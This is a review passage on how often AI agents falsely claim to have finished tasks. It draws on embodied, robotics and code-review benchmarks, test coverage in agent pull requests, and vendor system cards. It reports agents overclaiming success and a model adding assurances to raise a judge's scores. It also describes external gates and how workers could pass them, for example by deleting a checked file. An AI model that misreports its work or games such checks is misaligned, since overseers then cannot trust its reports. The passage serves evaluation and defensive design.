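*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measures separately whether an agent completes a task and whether it also reports the result correctly. In simulated homes, the agent has to find or move objects, or check whether a lamp is on. It sees a first-person picture at each step, gets no message about whether an action worked, and has to end the task with a report. One score counts the episodes in which the world ends up in the required state, and a second counts only those in which the agent also reports this correctly.

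| Model | Goal reached | Goal reached and correctly reported | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 24.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 69.9% |

InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 39.9% of episodes, about as often as Doubao, but correctly reported it in only 17.4%. In 201 of the 399 episodes in which it reached the goal, it ran out of steps without making a report, mostly because it kept moving around. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly reported most of the goals it reached, but it made more than three false reports for every correct one. As with stage reports during a task, a single accuracy figure would not distinguish missed reports from false ones.

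Across the ten models in the main comparison, between 65% and 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no measurable progress. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may misjudge what it sees, or may use the report as a default way to end the episode, but their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers also told the agent when it was too far from an object or when something blocked its path. With this feedback, the share of episodes in which Gemini reached the goal rose by 13.9 percentage points, and the share in which it correctly reported doing so rose by 13.0 points. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but its correct reports rose by less than one point, because it more often ran out of steps or still failed to reach the goal. Better information about individual actions therefore did little to increase correct reports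 from models whose reports were unreliable to begin with. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, so newer models may do better.

#### A setting where most success claims were right

The results look much better in *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), another staged study. An agent controls a simulated two-armed robot, either directly or by writing programs, in 25 tasks such as stacking objects or passing them between arms. The agent ends each attempt by calling a tool and stating whether it has succeeded. A hidden program then checks the outcome. The table gives the results of 75 attempts each for GPT-6 Astra and for Claude Opus 5, which ran in two different programs.

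| | GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5, benchmark's own program | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 55 | 37 | 34 |
| Correct claims of success | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| False claims of success | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Correct claims of failure | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Failed attempts without a claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |

In total, 120 of the 147 success claims were correct (82%). Astra claimed success in 98.2% of its successful attempts and 15.0% of its failed ones, so a success claim from Astra raised the odds that the attempt had succeeded by a factor of about 6.5. That factor is based on only three false claims and could easily be half as large, but it is still far above the 1.03 for Astra's approval of finished code in BOBA-Bench.

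The evidence for Opus 5 is weaker. Its failed attempts without a claim all ended because the agent hit a limit on tool calls or time, so nobody knows what it would have claimed. In the 50 failed attempts where it gave a verdict, it wrongly claimed success 24 times.

The 82% also depends on how often these agents succeed. Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in 20% of its attempts. If an agent with that success rate claimed success after its successes and after its failures at the same rates as Opus did in the benchmark's own program, only 42% of its success claims would be right.

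Two differences may explain why agents did better here than in OverclaimBench. They had to choose between success and failure, while a review report leaves room for vague wording. A camera image can also show whether a block is in the right place, whereas an agent that has skipped some files sees no result that looks wrong.

### Tests delivered with the code

When an agent proposes a change to a real project, it often includes new tests, which a reviewer may take as evidence that the agent has tested the change. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by five agents, most often OpenAI's Codex. When agents changed program code, they also changed tests in 49.6% of cases.

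Dipongkor and colleagues took merged pull requests from projects they could build, ran the tests with and without the agent's test changes, and recorded how many of the changed lines the tests executed.

| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests with code and test changes | 64 | 605 |
| Changed lines executed without the agent's test changes | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Changed lines executed with them | 86.1% | 34.5% |
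| Pull requests with any gain | 35.9% | 22.5% |

The low Java figure partly reflects how much the existing tests already covered. They executed every changed line in 42.2% of the Java pull requests, which fits 27 of the 64. Only the other 37 could show a gain, and 23 did. Existing tests seldom covered every changed line in Python. Of the Python pull requests without a gain, 74.8% contained new tests that didn't reach any more of the agent's changed lines. Error-handling code had the least testing, and in Python the tests missed 81.0% of the new lines in such blocks.

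These percentages only measure the share of lines that ran. A test can run a line without checking its result, and a new test can add a useful check to a line that other tests already run. Coverage alone therefore can't show whether a new test is useful.

Low coverage might also be normal for the projects involved, so agents' work needs to be compared with human work. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) examined 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects and found traces of an agent in 18,375 of them. Across all projects, pull requests with and without an agent changed tests about equally often (60.1% and 59.4%). But within the same project and for changes of the same size, the odds of a test change were 1.65 times as high when an agent took part. Pull requests with an agent added tests more often but modified or deleted existing ones less often.

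In the 95 projects they could build, Milanese and colleagues detected no difference between pull requests with and without an agent in how well tests covered the changed program code. Among pull requests that contained only tests, those with an agent covered 11.1 percentage points less of the code they exercised, but this result comes from only 11 projects. The low coverage in Dipongkor and colleagues' study may therefore be due more to the projects than to the agents, at least in Java. Both coverage comparisons use merged pull requests, which people may have corrected before merging, so they don't show how well agents test when nobody reviews their work.

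### Why agents might overclaim

Anthropic and OpenAI now track false completion claims in their own models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards (published accounts of a model's tests and risks) for Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic in its card for GPT-5.6.

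A company's published rate of false completion claims depends on whether it divides by all runs or only by incomplete ones. In OverclaimBench, Opus 5 falsely claimed a full review in 36% of all its runs but in 59% of its incomplete ones. A company could lower the first figure by getting the model to finish more of its work, even if the model's reports on unfinished work stayed just as misleading.

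According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims that o3, an earlier model, made about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts which looked successful. The company later trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but they still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. The benchmark included no version of the models without this training, so the result doesn't prove that the training failed. Admitting that a task is impossible may also be a different skill from admitting to having skipped some files.

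Smyth and colleagues suggest that training more generally rewards the appearance of completion. If a grader reads only the final report, a false claim of full review earns as much reward as a true one and takes less work. Admitting that the review was incomplete might earn less than either. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported. Training would then never have penalized false claims of completion, and these would appear only on longer or more tedious tasks.

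Yang and colleagues cite a related case from Qwen-AgentWorld, where a model learning to predict tool outputs began adding assurances of success to its predictions. The assurances raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate.

This explanation is a hypothesis, because neither OverclaimBench nor the SWE-chat study varied how the models were trained. Some false claims could come from an agent losing track of what it has read, especially after delegating part of the work, but that would hardly explain how an agent could open one proof and claim to have read 240. A developer could test the hypothesis by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a grader that reads only the final report and the other with a grader that also checks the record. If the hypothesis is right, the first copy should overclaim more often when its work is unfinished.

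Rewarding the second copy only for avoiding false claims would make a report that claims nothing the safest choice. Yang and colleagues therefore propose that evaluators also include reports that are too cautious, and score how faithful a report is separately from how well the agent did the task.

### A check the worker cannot edit

In most of the frameworks that Wang, Wang and Wu examined, a signal from the model decided whether the work continued. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, propose ignoring the agent's claim and letting a separate check decide. Each step of a workflow has a worker, a limit on attempts and a gate, which is a check that the worker can't edit, such as a test suite. The step counts as done only when it passes the gate. If a later step fails, the workflow can reopen an earlier one for repair.

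Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that such a workflow always ends. If n steps allow m₁ to mₙ attempts and the whole workflow allows R repairs, then

total attempts ≤ (R + 1) · (m₁ + … + mₙ)

A workflow with three steps, three attempts per step and two repairs in total can therefore take at most 27 attempts. The limit on repairs has to apply to the whole workflow because each repair restores the attempts of the steps it reopens. With a separate limit for each step, two steps could keep reopening each other forever.

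They also prove that a workflow can't report completion unless its log contains a gate verdict for every step. None of the conditions for completion depends on the worker's own claim. The log links its entries cryptographically, and an outsider can check the result using only the run's files.

The proof guarantees that a verdict exists but doesn't guarantee that it is correct. Bhardwaj and colleagues damaged the files that their own gates were supposed to check, to find out how often the gates pass bad work. They found 47 gates that could pass because the thing they checked was missing, so a worker could complete a step by deleting a file. Another gate was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for sources on a known list, so it never examined invented cases from other sources.

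After they repaired the gates, none of the 209 damaged versions that had guided the repairs passed. But 23.3% of versions with new kinds of damage passed the same repaired gates.

A gate that the worker can't edit can still share the worker's mistakes, just as a self-written test can. Bhardwaj and colleagues say their gates are independent in who can edit them, not in the errors they make. They allow a second model as an additional judge, but only if the work must pass both the judge and the gate. Adding the judge can therefore lower the rate of false accepts but never raise it, though it may reject more correct work.

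Retries make false accepts more likely. If a gate accepts wrong output 23.3% of the time and attempts are independent, a worker that is always wrong would get past it within three attempts 54.9% of the time (1 − 0.767³). The 23.3% rate is only an example, because an agent's own mistakes may be easier or harder to catch than deliberate damage. With the same gate, if it never rejects correct work and the worker is right 35% of the time, an accepted step is right 69.8% of the time. In a workflow of five such steps with independent errors, all five would be right only 16.6% of the time, even though the log would contain a passing verdict for each.
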